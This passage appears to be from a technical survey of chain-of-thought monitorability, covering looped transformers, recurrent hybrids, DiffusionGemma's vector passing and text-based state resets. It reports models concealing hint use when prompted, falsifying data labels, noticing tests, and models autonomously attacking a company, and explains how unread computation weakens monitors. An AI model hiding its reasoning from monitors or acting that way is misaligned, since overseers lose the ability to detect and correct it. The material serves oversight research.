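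AISI had little time for testing, and it warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the estimate. Competition mathematics is also a narrow field, where a well-trained model may recognize a solution that takes a person many steps to find. Astra's ability to solve problems that take a person thirty minutes therefore doesn't imply that it could silently plan sabotage that would take a person just as long to plan.

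OpenAI found that, with reasoning switched off, Astra could do many more kinds of task than earlier models, including tasks that demand an immediate numerical answer and so leave no room to reason in the output. OpenAI doesn't plan to offer this mode to customers. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) cites two further tests from September. Rohan Subramani found strong performance on questions that require combining several facts, and Neel Nanda found that Astra could solve complex reasoning tasks without a chain of thought.

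The increase in horizon is hard to attribute to depth alone. If Sol is at least as deep as GPT-4, Pachocki's figure means that Astra is at most twice as deep as Sol, yet Astra's horizon is more than eight times as long. Horizon and depth needn't rise in proportion, because a small increase in depth might let a model complete a calculation it couldn't finish before. But better knowledge and more efficient shortcuts would also lengthen the horizon without changing the depth.

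### Loops compared with ordinary layers

Pachocki's reply implies that a loop is no worse for oversight than the same number of ordinary layers. A monitor reads tokens, so oversight depends on how much computation the model can do between one token and the next. Running a block of 20 layers twice puts 40 layers between tokens, the same as building 40 separate layers. Developers have been adding layers for years, and safety researchers have not treated each addition as a breach of a norm. A loop may even add less than new layers would, because its second run reuses the same learned weights, while each new layer has its own.

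This is largely right as a claim about a single model, and NLS depth counts looped and ordinary layers in the same way. The claim holds only if Astra doesn't share its cache between loops, which is unclear from Pachocki's brief statement.

The main reply is that looping can add depth without adding parameters. Sheffield and colleagues found that depth has grown with the fourth root of active parameters, so doubling depth in the usual way has gone along with about $2^4 = 16$ times as many active parameters. A developer with a looped model can double the number of loops instead. Wang and colleagues did this with the 2.6-billion-parameter version of Ouro, which normally runs its layers four times per token. They ran its 48 stored layers eight times per token without retraining the model, which made it 384 layers deep.

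Extra loops take computing time that a developer could use for a longer chain of thought, and they may bring little benefit. On tasks where the prompt told the model to conceal its use of a hint, Ouro's average accuracy was 76.1% with four loops and 77.0% with eight. A model trained to use eight loops might gain more, though, and the commercial incentive is considerable. Kahn mentions studies in which looped transformers matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power.

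Greenblatt's objection is mainly about this incentive. From the press report, he judged that Astra's recurrence was limited and that the model still relied on written reasoning, though less than before. He was most concerned that developers would scale up the unread part until models reasoned almost entirely in vectors, which he thought would very likely destroy the value of chain-of-thought monitoring. After several OpenAI models autonomously attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, he and the other outside investigators had relied heavily on the models' chains of thought to work out what had happened.

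Several of the experts Kahn spoke to agreed. They were less worried that Astra itself was hard to monitor than that OpenAI had made the technique respectable. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, replied to Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not. Showing that Astra is only moderately deep doesn't answer this objection, which is about future models.

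### Whether the architecture caused the drop

Besides its reported loops, Astra differs from Sol in its greater capability, its pretraining data and the grading in its reinforcement learning. Pachocki attributes the trend partly to models now working in complex settings, where their reasoning blends with messages to people, other AI systems and tools. He also cites models' improved ability to reason about their own reasoning, and better pretraining, which has made them smarter even when they write nothing.

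OpenAI is "quite confident" that architecture doesn't explain Astra's increased control over its chain of thought. It has one good piece of evidence for this. Astra's control rose during reinforcement learning, while that of earlier models did not. A model's architecture stays the same during this training, so something about the training must have produced the rise. But a looped model might respond to the same training differently from an ordinary one. OpenAI's statement covers only control, but Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI researcher and first author on the 2025 paper about chain-of-thought monitoring, has gone further. He attributes the fall in monitorability to a jump in intelligence, without direct training pressure on the chain of thought or changes in architecture.

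The finding that Astra mostly just writes less fits both explanations. If loops let a model do more work per token, it will need fewer tokens and its chain of thought will get shorter, but better pretraining would have the same effect. Comparing only chains of equal length removes the main way loops could reduce monitorability, so a small remaining gap doesn't show that the architecture has little effect. Both explanations also predict the longer time horizon without written reasoning, so that result doesn't distinguish between them either.

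In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. The flags cover only misbehaviour that a monitor detects, so a model that writes down less could receive fewer without behaving better. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, measured behaviour more directly and found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But at its highest reasoning setting, Astra mentioned in about half of Apollo's samples that it was being tested, and Apollo doesn't consider the low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence about its alignment. Astra could be both better behaved and harder to monitor than Sol, and these results don't show how much it changed in either respect.

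A proper test would train models on the same data with the same reinforcement learning. Comparing a model that runs its layers once with one that loops the same layers would show the effect of the added loops. A third model, with as many separate layers as the looped model runs counting repeats, would show whether looping is worse for monitorability than ordinary depth. The third model would also have more parameters, so researchers would need another control for size, perhaps with narrower layers. They should compare the models first without controlling how much each writes, then at matched lengths to see whether the text itself is less informative. Redwood Research has asked companies to share evidence on how monitorability varies with architecture and training, but OpenAI has not published a comparison like this for Astra.

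### Experiments that vary the architecture

The nearest substitute is the study by Wang and colleagues, who varied the number of loops within two small Ouro models. They gave the models questions together with the correct answer, presented as the user's guess. A judge model then decided whether the chain of thought acknowledged the guess and relied on it. If $p_1$ is the share of correct answers with the guess and $p_0$ the share without it, at least

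$R = \dfrac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}$

of the correct answers must be due to the guess. The score is the share of correct answers that the judge flags, divided by $R$ and capped at 1. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time with the guess and 50% without it. Then $R = 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375$, and a judge that flags 30% of the correct answers scores 0.8. Unlike g-mean², this score has no penalty for false alarms.

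The clearest declines came when the prompt told the model to conceal the influence of the guess. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, monitorability fell on three kinds of question between four loops and eight:

| Questions | Four loops | Eight loops |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |

The scores changed little on the other five tasks. Wang and colleagues also tested whether changes in accuracy or in the length of the reasoning could explain the changes in monitorability, but found no significant correlation with either across both models and all eight tasks. In one logic puzzle, the larger model's chain of thought referred to the guess 22 times with four loops, six times with six loops and never with eight, although the final answer was the same.

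This is evidence that extra loops can make written reasoning less revealing, since the weights and training were identical. It doesn't show that a developer who trains a looped model will get the same result. Ouro normally runs four loops, so its written reasoning may change at six or eight because the model is outside its usual operating range, rather than because it is doing more of the work without writing it down. The latter explanation is less convincing because accuracy didn't consistently improve.

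Wang and colleagues also compared a looped model, Nanbeige4.2-3B, with six ordinary models of similar size, number of layers or total depth. Without an instruction to conceal, the looped model averaged 81.4% and the ordinary models between 67.2% and 76.9%. With the instruction, it scored 78.8%, near the top of the others' range of 66.2% to 79.3%. Looped models are therefore not always less monitorable, but the seven models also differ in training data and abilities. Nanbeige runs its 22 layers only twice, so the comparison provides little evidence about models that loop more times.

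Other evidence is mixed. Wang and colleagues cite a September 2026 forum post by Nick Kuhn, Alek Westover and a co-author, who found deep recurrent models less robustly monitorable than ordinary ones in one setting. Engels and colleagues ran the tests from Guan and colleagues on DiffusionGemma and its ordinary Gemma counterpart, and found similar monitorability. DiffusionGemma wrote shorter chains of thought, which would normally lower its score, so this result is somewhat stronger than it looks. But the model never misbehaved in the one outcome-property test available, so the comparison doesn't cover misbehavior, the kind of case that matters most for safety. DiffusionGemma also still writes long reasoning in blocks of text, and a monitor can read each block before the next begins.

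## Attempts to remove hidden state or make it readable

Getting rid of hidden state can mean any of three things, which the parity network illustrates. Replacing its loop with a feedforward network that merges pairs of bits removes the recurrence, but the result for each pair still never appears in the output. Wiping the hidden bit from time to time limits how long information survives without making it easier to read. Having the network write the bit out as a word makes it readable, provided that the next step gets its information only from the written word.

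### Building without recurrence

In 2018, most engineers still treated recurrent networks as the default for sequences. *An Empirical Evaluation of Generic Convolutional and Recurrent Networks for Sequence Modeling* (Bai, Kolter and Koltun, 2018) compared them with a feedforward design of about the same size, the temporal convolutional network (TCN). At each step, a TCN layer computes its output from a few values in the layer below, all from that step or earlier. The gap between these values doubles with each layer. With three values per layer and gaps of 1, 2 and 4, three layers cover $1 + 2 \times (1 + 2 + 4) = 15$ steps, and ten layers cover 2,047.

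The TCN did best on nine of eleven tests, including these (perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word):

| Task | Best recurrent network | TCN |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits read pixel by pixel (accuracy) | 96.2% | 99.0% |
| The same with the pixels shuffled (accuracy) | 87.3% | 97.2% |
| Bach chorales (loss, lower is better) | 8.43 | 8.10 |
| Next word, Wikitext-103 (perplexity, lower is better) | 48.4 | 45.2 |
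| Next word, Penn Treebank (perplexity, lower is better) | 78.9 | 88.7 |

A well-tuned LSTM beat the TCN on Penn Treebank, a much smaller collection of text than Wikitext-103, and a GRU was marginally ahead of it on a simple adding task. A recurrent network can in principle remember an input forever, but when these networks had to repeat ten digits after a long gap, the LSTM's accuracy fell below 20% before the gap reached 50 steps and the GRU's before it reached 200. The TCN made no errors at any length tested.

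These models were small by current standards, with at most about 13 million parameters on the nine tasks for which Bai and colleagues list a size. A TCN also can't compute the parity of a string longer than its window, because it never sees the earlier bits. The numbers inside its layers remain unread, as in a transformer, but the chain of unread computation can't grow with the length of the text. For tasks that fit in the window, the design therefore removes the part of hidden state that worries overseers most.

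### When old inputs fade

Miller and Hardt (2018), in *Stable Recurrent Models*, explain why a feedforward network can often replace a recurrent one. They call a recurrent network stable if every step brings any two states closer together by at least a fixed factor $\lambda$ below 1:

$\lVert f(h, x) - f(h', x) \rVert \le \lambda \lVert h - h' \rVert$

Suppose one copy of the network has read the whole text, while another started from a blank state only $k$ tokens ago. Both copies receive the same last $k$ inputs, and each input shrinks the difference between their states by at least the factor $\lambda$. If a single input can add at most $M$ to the state, the state never exceeds $M/(1-\lambda)$, so after $k$ steps

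$\lVert h_t - h_t^{(k)} \rVert \le \lambda^k \dfrac{M}{1-\lambda}$

The second copy depends only on the last $k$ inputs, which is what Miller and Hardt mean by feedforward. For a large enough $k$, the two copies make nearly the same predictions.

For example, if the update is $h_t = 0.9\,h_{t-1} + x_t$ with inputs between −1 and 1, the state never exceeds 10. Since $10 \times 0.9^{66}$ is just under 0.01, the last 66 tokens are enough to compute the state to within 0.01, however long the text is. With a factor of 0.99, the same precision requires 917 tokens.

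The parity network isn't stable, because an incoming 1 swaps the states 0 and 1 and leaves them as far apart as before. The first bit of a string therefore affects the answer however long the string is. The sentiment network with the line attractor is a borderline case. Its time constant is around 1,000 tokens, so a word's effect takes about 4,600 tokens to fade to 1%, and a window that reproduced the network's state would have to cover a whole typical review.

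Miller and Hardt also retrained recurrent networks while forcing them to be stable. Simple recurrent networks did about as well as before on all four tasks. LSTMs did as well on music and nearly as well at labelling words in flight queries, but their perplexity on next-word prediction rose from 95.7 to 113.2. Miller and Hardt think this gap overstates the need for instability, because the ordinary LSTMs also behaved stably on real text if 80 to 100 steps were counted as one. Lengthening the window for those LSTMs also brought diminishing returns. They conjecture that feedforward networks can always approximate recurrent networks trained in practice.

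That seems plausible for the language models of 2018, which made little use of distant text. It seems less plausible for the recurrent networks that Merrill and colleagues trained to track rearrangements, because every past rearrangement affects the answer. *Feed-forward approximations to dynamic recurrent network architectures* (2017) also warns that such approximations become inaccurate when the recurrent network oscillates or is unstable. The method therefore works best on networks whose hidden state doesn't retain information for long.

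### Unrolling a loop

Miller and Hardt point out that an engineer can unroll the windowed network, building it as $k$ separate layers that each have a copy of the same weights. Unrolling the parity network for the string 1 0 1 1 gives four layers, which compute the values 1, 1, 0 and 1. No result re-enters an earlier layer, so the recurrence is gone. But these four values are the same as the old hidden bits, the network still outputs only "odd", and the longest unread path still has four steps.

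The same is true of looped transformers. Unrolling a 60-layer model that loops three times gives a 180-layer feedforward model with the same activations, outputs and NLS depth (16,020). If further training then lets the copied layers diverge, an analyst has 180 different layers to explain instead of 60. Limiting the window to $k$ tokens does help, because it caps the length of the unread chain, but it helps just as much without unrolling.

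An overseer learns little from knowing that two models give the same outputs. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) proves that for any transformer that writes $m$ reasoning steps, there is a looped transformer with only a few more layers that gives the same output after $m$ loops, using $m$ blank tokens in place of the written steps. A monitor could read the first model's steps but would find only blanks in the looped model. Oversight depends on where intermediate results become readable, and a design can change that for better or worse whether or not it contains a loop.

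### Clearing and shortening the state

A transformer has no loop over tokens, but its KV cache is also a state that it carries forward. Oren, Hassid and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs*, make this precise by letting the state of a recurrent network have several rows. If $g(t)$ is the number of rows after $t$ tokens, then

- $g(t) = 1$ gives an ordinary recurrent network,
- $g(t) = t$ gives a transformer, whose cache gains one row (a key and a value) per token in each layer,
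- $g(t) = \min(t, k)$ gives a transformer whose cache stops growing at $k$ rows.

To keep the cache at $k$ rows, the program has to drop a row whenever a new one arrives. Oren and colleagues drop the token that currently receives the least attention, a rule they call TOVA, which needs no retraining. They tested it mainly on texts of up to 4,096 tokens, using models of about 7 billion parameters and, for story writing, one of 13 billion. On passages from books, a cache of 512 tokens, an eighth of the full size, kept perplexity within 0.4 points of the full model's. Summarization needed an eighth to a quarter of the cache to come within a point of the full model, and answering questions about specific details in scientific papers needed half. In story writing, GPT-4 preferred the full model's version in 47% of comparisons when the cache held 256 tokens, but in 6% when it held 1,024.

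About three-quarters of the rows TOVA kept belonged to recent tokens. It always kept the first token, and it kept punctuation, possessive endings and proper nouns longer than most other tokens.

Dropping entries from the cache doesn't make the remaining ones easier to read. A model that keeps an eighth of its cache can still have information from the rest of the text, because above the first layer it computes each token's key and value after attention has mixed in earlier tokens, including ones whose entries are later dropped. But a monitor that reads all 4,096 tokens would overestimate how much of the text the model can still look up word for word.

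Selective clearing is harder in a recurrent state, where every token writes to the same numbers. *Stuffed Mamba* (2024) describes Mamba models as unable to forget. One proposed remedy for their failures on long texts is to scale down the step size, which controls how strongly each token changes the state. Across the range of scales the researchers tried, Mamba-2 could almost never retrieve a passkey hidden in a long text. Others have made Mamba update its state only at selected tokens, but *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (2025) notes that this is equivalent to giving the model a shorter text.

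### Converting one architecture into another

Developers can also use distillation to change how an existing model stores information about earlier input. In distillation, a new network (the student) learns to reproduce the outputs or activations of a trained one (the teacher). Most such conversions turn transformers into recurrent models to save memory on long texts. Although these conversions add recurrence instead of removing it, they show which abilities depend on which kind of storage.

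Early work, such as *Finetuning Pretrained Transformers into RNNs* (2021), initialized a recurrent model with a transformer's weights and trained it further on the original data. *Transformers to SSMs* (Bick, Li and colleagues, 2024) trained a Mamba-type student to match its teacher in three stages. The student learned to reproduce the teacher's matrices that mix information between tokens, then the output of each block, and finally the predictions. With less than 1% of the usual training data, it outperformed all earlier open models that weren't transformers. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) lists other conversions with modest losses. Liger recovered 93% of its teacher's performance, and another conversion narrowed the gap on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, to 1% or less for models with 8 billion parameters.

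These overall scores can hide a severe loss of one kind of ability. *DreamingGoose* (2026) converts a transformer into a recurrent diffusion model and finds that the converted students keep some of the teacher's knowledge but lose all its in-context abilities, such as looking up a value in a table given earlier in the sequence. The researchers restored lookup by gradually lengthening the gap between the table and the question. One of three training runs learned to retrieve when the gap grew on a fixed schedule, compared with all three when it grew only while the model was still retrieving accurately.

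*Distilling to Hybrid Attention Models via KL-Guided Layer Selection* (2025) reports that purely recurrent students have often done worse than their teachers. Many developers now keep some attention for this reason. *Priming* (2026) keeps the attention layers whose patterns are hardest for a recurrent layer to imitate. In *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2026) kept only the individual attention heads that retrieval depends on. In a model with a billion parameters, keeping ten heads (2% of the total) recovered over 95% of the teacher's performance on retrieval-heavy tasks. Keeping these heads also let them cut the recurrent state to an eighth of its size with limited loss.

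That last result is the most useful one here for reducing hidden state. It suggests that a large recurrent state partly compensates for missing attention, and that a few attention heads can serve the same function. The cache entries of those heads are easier to trace to particular tokens than the recurrent state is, though they aren't readable either. The smaller state may still control behavior that retrieval tests don't measure, such as whether the model follows an earlier instruction.

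Song, Athiwaratkun and Xu (2026), in *Taylor-Calibrate*, call conversion "still brittle" because the original model's attention weights don't determine how fast the new recurrent layers should forget or how strongly they should write. *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (2026) warns that its conversion may weaken the instruction-following and alignment that the original model acquired late in training, and calls this a common shortcoming of existing methods. The converted model therefore needs its own safety evaluation.

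Converting a recurrent model into a feedforward one would be closer to removal, but researchers have tried it less often. *Recurrent Neural Network Training with Dark Knowledge Transfer* (2015) mentions an early example, although its own experiments went the other way. Abnar, Dehghani and Zuidema (2020), in *Transferring Inductive Biases through Knowledge Distillation*, trained small transformers on the outputs of an LSTM. The task was to choose a singular or plural verb, as in "The keys to the cabinet are", and the LSTM got 97.7% right:

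| Student | Trained alone | Taught by the LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 95.4% | 96.0% |
| Transformer that can't look ahead | 96.4% | 97.2% |
| The same, with one set of weights reused in every layer | 96.9% | 97.5% |

The ordinary transformer closed about a quarter of the gap. The student that came closest to the LSTM applies the same layer repeatedly, so it is still recurrent, but across layers instead of tokens. Abnar and colleagues also found that the students' internal representations became more like the LSTM's, though the students had learned only from its outputs. The students therefore still had vectors that nobody had interpreted, with some of the same structure as the LSTM's. These results come from small models, so they don't establish whether a developer could turn a hybrid such as Kimi K3 back into a transformer, or how much performance would be lost.

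### Carrying the state in text

Clearing the state is much more useful for oversight if text takes its place. *The Markovian Thinker* (Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues, 2025) introduces Delethink, which does this to reduce the compute needed for long reasoning. The model reasons in chunks of about 8,000 tokens. At the end of each chunk, the program deletes everything except the question, the first hundred tokens of the reasoning and the last 4,000 or so. It also clears the KV cache, so the model must reprocess the remaining text. Each chunk after the first adds about 4,000 new tokens, so five chunks give about 24,000.

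The model learns through reinforcement learning to write down, near the end of each chunk, whatever it will need in the next one. A model with 1.5 billion parameters trained this way did at least as well in mathematics as one trained to reason in a single text of 24,000 tokens. Larger models, including one with 120 billion parameters, often managed the resets between chunks without special training.

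No vector survives a reset, so an auditor who reads the carried text has seen everything the next chunk can use. Resets barely change opaque serial depth in an ordinary transformer, where it already stops at every token. They would matter more in a model that reasons in vectors or shares its cache between loops, because no unread chain of computation could continue past the end of a chunk. Aghajohari and colleagues suggest that recurrent architectures could suit reasoning in chunks, though their reason is efficiency.

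However, this training doesn't reward the model for writing text that people can understand. The text only has to be useful to the model, so enough training could turn it into a private shorthand. Researchers could easily apply the paraphrase test that Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest by rewording the carried text at each reset and checking whether the model continues equally well.

The earlier method InftyThink has the model summarize its reasoning and continue from the summary. Aghajohari and colleagues criticize it for teaching one fixed style from a handmade dataset. *InftyThink+* (2026) develops the approach with reinforcement learning. A summary is quicker to read than 4,000 tokens of reasoning, but it may leave out the step an auditor is looking for, so the program would also have to log the full reasoning, which the model no longer sees.

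Text can replace vector memory between sessions in the same way. If RPMem stored written statements instead of a block of numbers, people could read everything that passed from one session to the next. The statements would have to cover instructions as well as facts about the user, because the recurrent state in hybrids carries both. A summary that left out an instruction to answer in French, for example, would change the model's behaviour even if it got every fact right. A short text can't preserve every detail of a long session, but that limit applies to any state of fixed size.

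### DiffusionGemma

The methods above choose a few points at which only text gets through. Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma, released in June 2026, passes vectors far more often, and Engels and colleagues tested whether a small number of readable tokens could replace them. The model is an adaptation of Gemma 4 26B A4B, an ordinary transformer, and writes in blocks of 256 tokens. It revises each block in up to 48 rounds, called denoising steps:

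1. The model receives the prompt, the current draft and one vector for each position in the draft. The first draft consists of random tokens, and the first vectors are all zeros.
2. It runs through its layers once, with every position able to attend to later positions as well as earlier ones, and gives each possible token a probability at each position.
3. The program draws a token for every position. It keeps the tokens at positions where the model is fairly certain and puts random tokens in the others.
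4. It also computes a new vector for each position by averaging the embeddings of all tokens in the vocabulary, weighted by their probabilities: $s_i = \sum_v p_{i,v}\, e_v$.

An embedding is the vector that represents a token at the model's input. If the model gives "river" a probability of 0.6 and "money" 0.4, the vector passed to the next round is 0.6 times the embedding of "river" plus 0.4 times that of "money". When the model is this uncertain about a position, the draft may contain only a random token there, so the model's tentative guesses reach the next round mainly through these vectors.

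How deep the unread computation is depends almost entirely on whether these vectors count as readable. For texts of 256,000 tokens, Engels and colleagues calculated the following upper bounds:

| Model | Opaque serial depth | Relative to Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, vectors readable | 23,571 | 1.1 |
| DiffusionGemma, vectors unreadable | 608,016 | 28.6 |

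The last figure assumes all 48 rounds. The model usually stops after 12 to 16, which would make it about a third as large.

Engels and colleagues tested how much information the vectors carry by restricting what went into them. In one version, only the eight most probable tokens at each position kept their probabilities, and the program spread the remaining probability evenly over all other tokens. In another, only tokens with a probability above 3% kept theirs. Neither restriction lowered the model's scores on tests of coding, competition mathematics and science, so the model doesn't seem to need the information they removed, at least on average.

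The remaining tokens still have to make sense to a reader. Engels and colleagues ran the model on 800 prompts from real user conversations and compared its intermediate tokens with the finished text. They counted a token as explained if it matched, or was similar in meaning to, a final token within ten places of its position. Of the tokens with a probability above 3%, more than 85% were explained even in the earliest rounds. The eight most probable tokens were less readable, especially in late rounds, when the model is usually almost certain of one token and the other seven are close to noise. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out hidden reasoning in those seven.

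The 3% threshold therefore gives the better case for calling the vectors readable, but the case has gaps. The restrictions preserve the exact probabilities of the surviving tokens, which could carry information beyond the words themselves. Most of the conversations used to classify the tokens were also easier than the mathematics and coding problems where long unread reasoning would help the model most. And a token that resembles the finished text may still have served another purpose. In the number series where "Gold" replaces a final 3, the temporary 3 might well count as similar to some nearby digit, although the model was using it to calculate later terms.

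Showing that a model can do without a channel does not close the channel. The released model still passes the full vectors, so it could use them on some unusual problem even if its average score doesn't depend on them. A developer could enforce the restriction whenever the model runs, but Sheffield and colleagues would still count the vectors as unreadable, because their rule excludes blends of tokens. Satisfying that rule would require passing only the sampled tokens from round to round, which is a stricter restriction.

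Readable drafts can also be hard to follow. When DiffusionGemma was asked how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, and told to give the answer before the reasoning, it first put 9. It then filled in the reasoning further down and went back to change the answer to 8. Only the drafts show that the reasoning came before the final answer, since the finished text puts the answer first. In an earlier round, the model was undecided between a one-digit and a two-digit answer, which would shift every later word by one place, so its vectors blended two versions of the same sentence. An observer could read each token but would have to work out which ones belonged together. Engels and colleagues find this somewhat concerning because a model might use such blending to keep several lines of thought going, though they saw it used only for spacing.

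DiffusionGemma's monitorability scores were similar to Gemma 4's, but they come from answers that ran over many blocks. They don't measure how well a monitor would do on reasoning that fits inside a single block, and future models may have much larger blocks.

Engels and colleagues warn against applying their results to other models that reason in vectors. DiffusionGemma builds its vectors out of token embeddings, which pushes them towards something that words can express, whereas COCONUT feeds back its final vector without this step. A different architecture, or heavy reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers, could make the vectors much harder to read. Engels and colleagues therefore want developers to repeat these tests on each new model.

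## Measured performance and cost

Developers add hidden state to language models for two reasons. State that passes from token to token saves memory and speeds up work on long texts. State that passes between loops or reasoning steps replaces words the model would otherwise write, so the model generates fewer tokens.

### Memory at different lengths

Consider a transformer with 48 layers, each storing 8 keys and 8 values per token. Each key or value has 128 numbers, and each number takes 16 bits, or 2 bytes. For every token, one layer stores

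$2 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 = 4{,}096 \text{ bytes} = 4 \text{ KiB}$

The 48 layers together store 192 KiB per token, so a single conversation of 131,072 tokens takes up 24 GiB of memory on top of the model's weights. (A KiB is 1,024 bytes and a GiB is 1,048,576 KiB.)

A linear recurrent layer with 32 heads, each holding a state of 128 by 128 numbers, stores $32 \times 128 \times 128 \times 2$ bytes, or 1 MiB. A model with 48 such layers needs 48 MiB at any length. A hybrid with three recurrent layers for each attention layer has 36 recurrent layers, which take up 36 MiB, and 12 attention layers, which add 48 KiB per token:

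| Length in tokens | Transformer | Recurrent layers only | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 48 MiB | 48 MiB | 48 MiB |
| 8,192 | 1.5 GiB | 48 MiB | 420 MiB |
| 131,072 | 24 GiB | 48 MiB | 6.04 GiB |
| 1,048,576 | 192 GiB | 48 MiB | 48.04 GiB |

Below 256 tokens, the recurrent state takes up more memory than the cache. On long texts, the hybrid saves almost exactly three-quarters of the memory. It still needs the remaining quarter because the cache in its 12 attention layers keeps growing.

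According to SGLang, an open-source program for running language models, Kimi K3 uses attention in 24 of its 93 layers and compresses the keys and values, so each attention layer stores about 1.125 KB per token on every GPU. A request of a million tokens therefore needs about 27 GB of cache per GPU, plus 54 MB for the recurrent state. If all 93 layers used compressed attention, the request would need about 105 GB. Without compression, each attention layer would store more than 40 times as much.

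Recurrence therefore reduces the memory K3 needs for a text of this length by a factor of about four, compared with more than 40 for compression. A developer who avoids recurrent state can still compress the cache, and loses only the smaller reduction.

The saving also depends on what the recurrent layers replace. In Olmo 3, a transformer from the Allen Institute for AI, three of every four layers attend only to the latest 4,096 tokens. With 8 keys and values per token, each of these limited layers stores at most 16 MiB, while a layer with full attention over a 32,000-token text stores 128 MiB. Olmo Hybrid replaces the limited layers with Gated DeltaNet layers that store about 1 MiB each. By these figures, a group of four layers shrinks from 176 MiB to about 131 MiB, a saving of only about a quarter.

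### Hybrids and transformers trained alike

Released models differ in their data and training as well as their architecture, so comparing them reveals little about the effect of recurrence. A better test is to train models with and without recurrence in the same way. *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (Waleffe et al., 2024) is an early example, and it describes a hybrid model called Mamba-2-Hybrid. Merrill and colleagues cite it as evidence that hybrids are good at copying, which is difficult for purely recurrent models. Later hybrids include Nvidia's Nemotron-H and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Qwen 3.5. In April 2026, Merrill and colleagues called the results of such models encouraging, but said that the field still lacked a controlled comparison with transformers at large scale.

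The closest earlier attempt came from the developers of the Kimi models. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi Linear*, compared three models with 48 billion parameters each, of which 3 billion are active for any one token. All three learned from the same 1.4 trillion tokens. The first used compressed attention in every layer. The second had three Gated DeltaNet layers for each attention layer. The third, Kimi Linear, used Kimi Delta Attention instead, which gives each channel of the state its own decay factor where Gated DeltaNet has one per head. The tables in *Kimi Linear* include these scores:

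| Test | Transformer | Gated DeltaNet hybrid | Kimi Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 47.2 | 47.9 | 51.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 83.7 | 81.7 | 83.9 |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 54.7 | 54.1 | 54.7 |
| EvalPlus (coding) | 59.5 | 63.1 | 60.2 |
| RULER (retrieval from long texts) | 81.3 | 80.5 | 84.3 |
| Average of the long-text tests | 52.2 | 51.2 | 54.5 |

Kimi Linear matched or outperformed the transformer on nearly every test of the base models, though their mathematics scores were nearly equal. The Gated DeltaNet hybrid performed worse than the transformer on long texts, so the kind of recurrent layer matters. After the same instruction training, Kimi Linear scored five points higher than the transformer on a set of hard science questions and slightly lower on two other tests. Its accuracy also rose faster than the transformer's during reinforcement learning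 on mathematics.

The long-text result may also be due to Kimi Linear's lack of position encoding in its attention layers. Transformers usually use this encoding to mark each token's place in the text, but Kimi Linear's recurrent layers already register the order of the tokens. A version of Kimi Linear that kept the usual encoding averaged 51.8, slightly below the transformer. The recurrent layers may have made it possible to drop the encoding, but they brought no gain on long texts when the encoding was kept.

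Zhang and colleagues developed the architecture they were testing, so independent replication would be valuable. In a separate series of smaller models, they tuned the training settings for the transformer at each size and reused them for the hybrid. This favored the transformer, but the hybrid still made better use of its training compute.

*Olmo Hybrid*, by Merrill and colleagues, compares a hybrid with 7.0 billion parameters, trained on 6 trillion tokens, with Olmo 3, which has 6.8 billion parameters. They adjusted the hybrid's shape so that it trained about as fast as Olmo 3. The hybrid reached the same loss (error at predicting text) with 35% fewer tokens, or about 2 trillion fewer on a run of 6 trillion, and the same MMLU score with 49% fewer.

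The benchmark scores are less one-sided. At the end of pretraining, the hybrid was ahead of Olmo 3 in mathematics (27.0 to 23.3) but behind in coding (17.1 to 19.6). After a further stage of training on selected data, it led in all five main areas, by 0.8 to 3.6 points. The two models' data and batch size differed somewhat at that stage, so the pretraining comparison is cleaner. The same institute built both models, but it has published the training logs and code for others to check.

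For retrieval from long texts, Merrill and colleagues tried two ways of extending the hybrid to longer inputs. One was the method they had used for Olmo 3, and the other removed the position encoding:

| RULER score by length in tokens | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 95.8 | 89.3 | 83.2 | 78.9 | 70.9 |
| Hybrid, same method | 92.8 | 91.3 | 90.0 | 84.7 | 76.9 |
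| Hybrid, no position encoding | 92.2 | 89.8 | 88.4 | 86.2 | 85.0 |

The paper's headline gain of 14.1 points at 64,000 tokens is for the version without the encoding. When both models use the same method, the gain is 6 points. The hybrid scores lower at 4,000 tokens and higher only at lengths that exceed the 4,096-token window of most of Olmo 3's layers. This suggests that recurrent layers carry information over long distances better than windowed attention does, but it doesn't show that they beat full attention.

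Kimi K3 shows that a hybrid can come close to the frontier. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active for each token. In its developers' own tests, it trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol but beats every other model they compared it with. They also report that K3 turns training compute into ability about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor, Kimi K2. They credit this gain to the combined changes in the attention, the connections between layers, the expert layers, the training recipe and the data. Without a version of K3 that uses full attention, nobody can say how much of the gain comes from recurrence.

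### Speed and the reuse of shared text

A transformer goes through its stored keys and values each time it generates a token, so generation slows down as the text grows. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, Kimi Linear generated tokens up to six times as fast as the full-attention model at a length of a million tokens. It also read input 2.9 times as fast at that length and 2.3 times as fast at 512,000 tokens. Between 4,000 and 16,000 tokens, the two models read input at about the same speed. A developer whose users send short prompts would therefore gain little speed from a hybrid like Kimi Linear.

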